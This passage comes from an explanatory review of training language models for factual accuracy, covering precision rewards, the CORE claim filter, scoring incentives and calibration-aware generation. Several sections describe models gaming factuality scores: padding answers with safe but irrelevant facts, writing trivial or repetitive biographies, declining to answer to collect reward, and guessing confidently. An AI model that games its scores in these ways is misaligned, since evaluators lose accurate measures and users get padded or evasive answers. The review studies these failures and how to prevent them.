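| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
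| Online, all three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that training on precision alone can make answers much shorter. The imitation stage is consistent with this, since the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. To prevent the same problem in DPO, they paired only answers of similar length.

In the online run with only the precision term, however, the number of supported claims rose. The "+1" in the formula is a likely reason. It is there to prevent division by zero, but it also rewards length. A single supported claim scores 1/2, 30 supported claims score 30/31, and a refusal scores 0. The model can therefore raise its score by adding safe facts, even irrelevant ones.

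The win rate fell to 43.5 percent, seemingly because some of the facts had little to do with the question and rewarding detail made the problem worse. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

Rewarding relevance fixed much of this. The main published model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0, and its average precision is 23.1 points above the starting model's. But the fix may be incomplete, because on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer while the win rate was only 47.1 percent. The model had no search engine, so some of the extra facts may still have been general background.

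The researchers tested the model with the original version of VeriScore and a different judge for relevance. This reduces the risk that the model had only learned the quirks of the program used in training, but no human checked the results.

### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write bad biographies to find out how far triviality and repetition could raise a score. One version of Mistral 7B produced uninformative facts, such as that a footballer is part of a football squad, and another repeated easy facts in different words. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write uninformative biographies.

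| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 scored much higher than the normal version of Mistral on FActScore, even though its text contained almost no information. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

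Core filters claims between the splitting and checking steps. It selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another, so "Brandt has ships" and "Brandt has four ships" cannot both be selected. A minimum share of the selected claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits splitting errors.

A claim's weight depends on how surprising it is. The researchers first list statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A language model then estimates the probability of the claim c given each of these statements h:

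weight(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h)

A claim that is certain given one of the statements has a weight of −log 1 = 0, while a claim whose highest probability given any of them is 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core removes claims that follow from the list, and the checker then scores the rest.

These experiments show that trivial and repetitive text can inflate a score, but they don't show that ordinary factuality training produces such text. Core also can't detect a misleading selection of informative facts. The claims in the ferry answer are distinct and specific, so they would probably all pass the filter.

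### Rewards for guessing and for silence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests encourage the opposite fault, guessing when unsure. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when unsure will rank above the one that admits it is unsure.

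"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but could still score it below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much if the main tests continue to reward guessing.

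Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure should decline to answer. (The paper gives the penalty as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

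If S of the N claims in a long answer are supported, adding another claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being supported is greater than S ÷ N. A model whose answer is 90 percent precise should therefore omit a claim it is 80 percent sure of. The table compares the incentives, assuming that the checker is always right.

| Scoring method | A further claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above |
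|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong test of that claim | 0 |
| F1@K, with fewer than K supported claims | half the current score |
| Confidence target of 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Precision alone | the answer's current precision |

Suppose a biography of Marta Brandt has six facts that the model has full confidence in, and the model could add a birth year that has a 50 percent chance of being right. Right-or-wrong grading of a question about her birth year would reward the guess. So would F1@10, because the current score is 0.75 and adding a fact raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 0.375. Precision alone and the confidence target would both favour leaving the year out. None of these rules gives extra credit for marking the year as a guess.

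Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives rather than from a training experiment, but other studies show that models respond to rewards for admitting ignorance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for short answers that are correct or express uncertainty, and 0 for incorrect ones. After this training, Qwen3 8B declined to answer 55.2 percent of PopQA questions, having rarely declined before. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent.

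Under that reward, declining never scores lower than answering, so a model could get the maximum reward by declining every time. The trained model didn't always decline, perhaps because the method also penalises large departures from the starting model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

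These abstentions resulted from explicit rewards. The corresponding shortcuts under precision scoring would be to answer only the easiest questions or state only the safest fact, but these are still predictions. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) leaves the balance between precision and detail to the user, and trains a model to aim for the level of factuality the prompt requests.

### Calibration-aware generation

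Declining to answer is a crude remedy for a long answer that is mostly right. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, instead train models to judge each step of their reasoning and leave the unreliable parts out of the final answer. They call this calibration-aware generation. The training data come from the following procedure:

1. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
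2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step and labels the step "reliable" if the share supported reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. The trained model then writes its own labels, without a search engine. The table compares it with other methods, averaged over five sets of questions.

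| Percent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| … trained to abstain | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| … online training with VeriScore | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| … calibration-aware training | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| … trained to abstain | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| … online training with VeriScore | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| … calibration-aware training | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

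The models trained to abstain probably score so badly because a refusal counts as zero. The online method is based on one Chen and colleagues proposed, but here it raised Llama's recall and left its precision almost unchanged. The two studies used different training questions and different models to run VeriScore, so the large precision gain that Chen and colleagues reported may depend on their setup.

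Calibration-aware generation made the final answers of three Qwen3 models 56 to 63 percent shorter. The modest loss of recall may understate how much information the answers lost, because an answer with 2K supported claims could lose half of them without lowering its recall.

The labels affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed some "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. The model thus labels how reliable its reasoning is and uses those labels when it writes the answer, which is closer to honest reporting than a reward for precision alone requires.

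But the method doesn't teach the model to share its doubts with the reader. The rewriting instructions require GPT-5 to treat reliable steps as fully correct and state them without hedging, and allow it to soften or omit the rest. The best thresholds were around 0.4 to 0.5, so a step can count as reliable even if half of its claims are unsupported. The training data can therefore include doubtful claims stated confidently. The labels also come from web evidence, so they teach the model to predict what a search will support rather than to report how sure it was before training.

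### Honesty before and after training

*FactAlign*, Chen and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues measure precision, completeness, and answer quality. None reports a test that compares the model's statements with its beliefs before and after training, so their results don't show whether training made the models more or less honest.

The nearest evidence concerns whether models can recognise their own errors. The model in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Luo and colleagues found that their models' reliability labels matched the facts better than untrained models' judgments did. Both findings suggest that training can help a model avoid statements likely to be false. They don't show what a model would say about a subject it knows well if it had a reason to mislead.

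A direct test would give the same model MASK's pressure prompts and neutral questions before and after factuality training. Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison for training on user satisfaction. The test would need to count evasive answers separately from honest ones, because factuality training may teach a model to say less. It would also need to measure the model's beliefs again after training, since training may change its answers to the neutral questions too.
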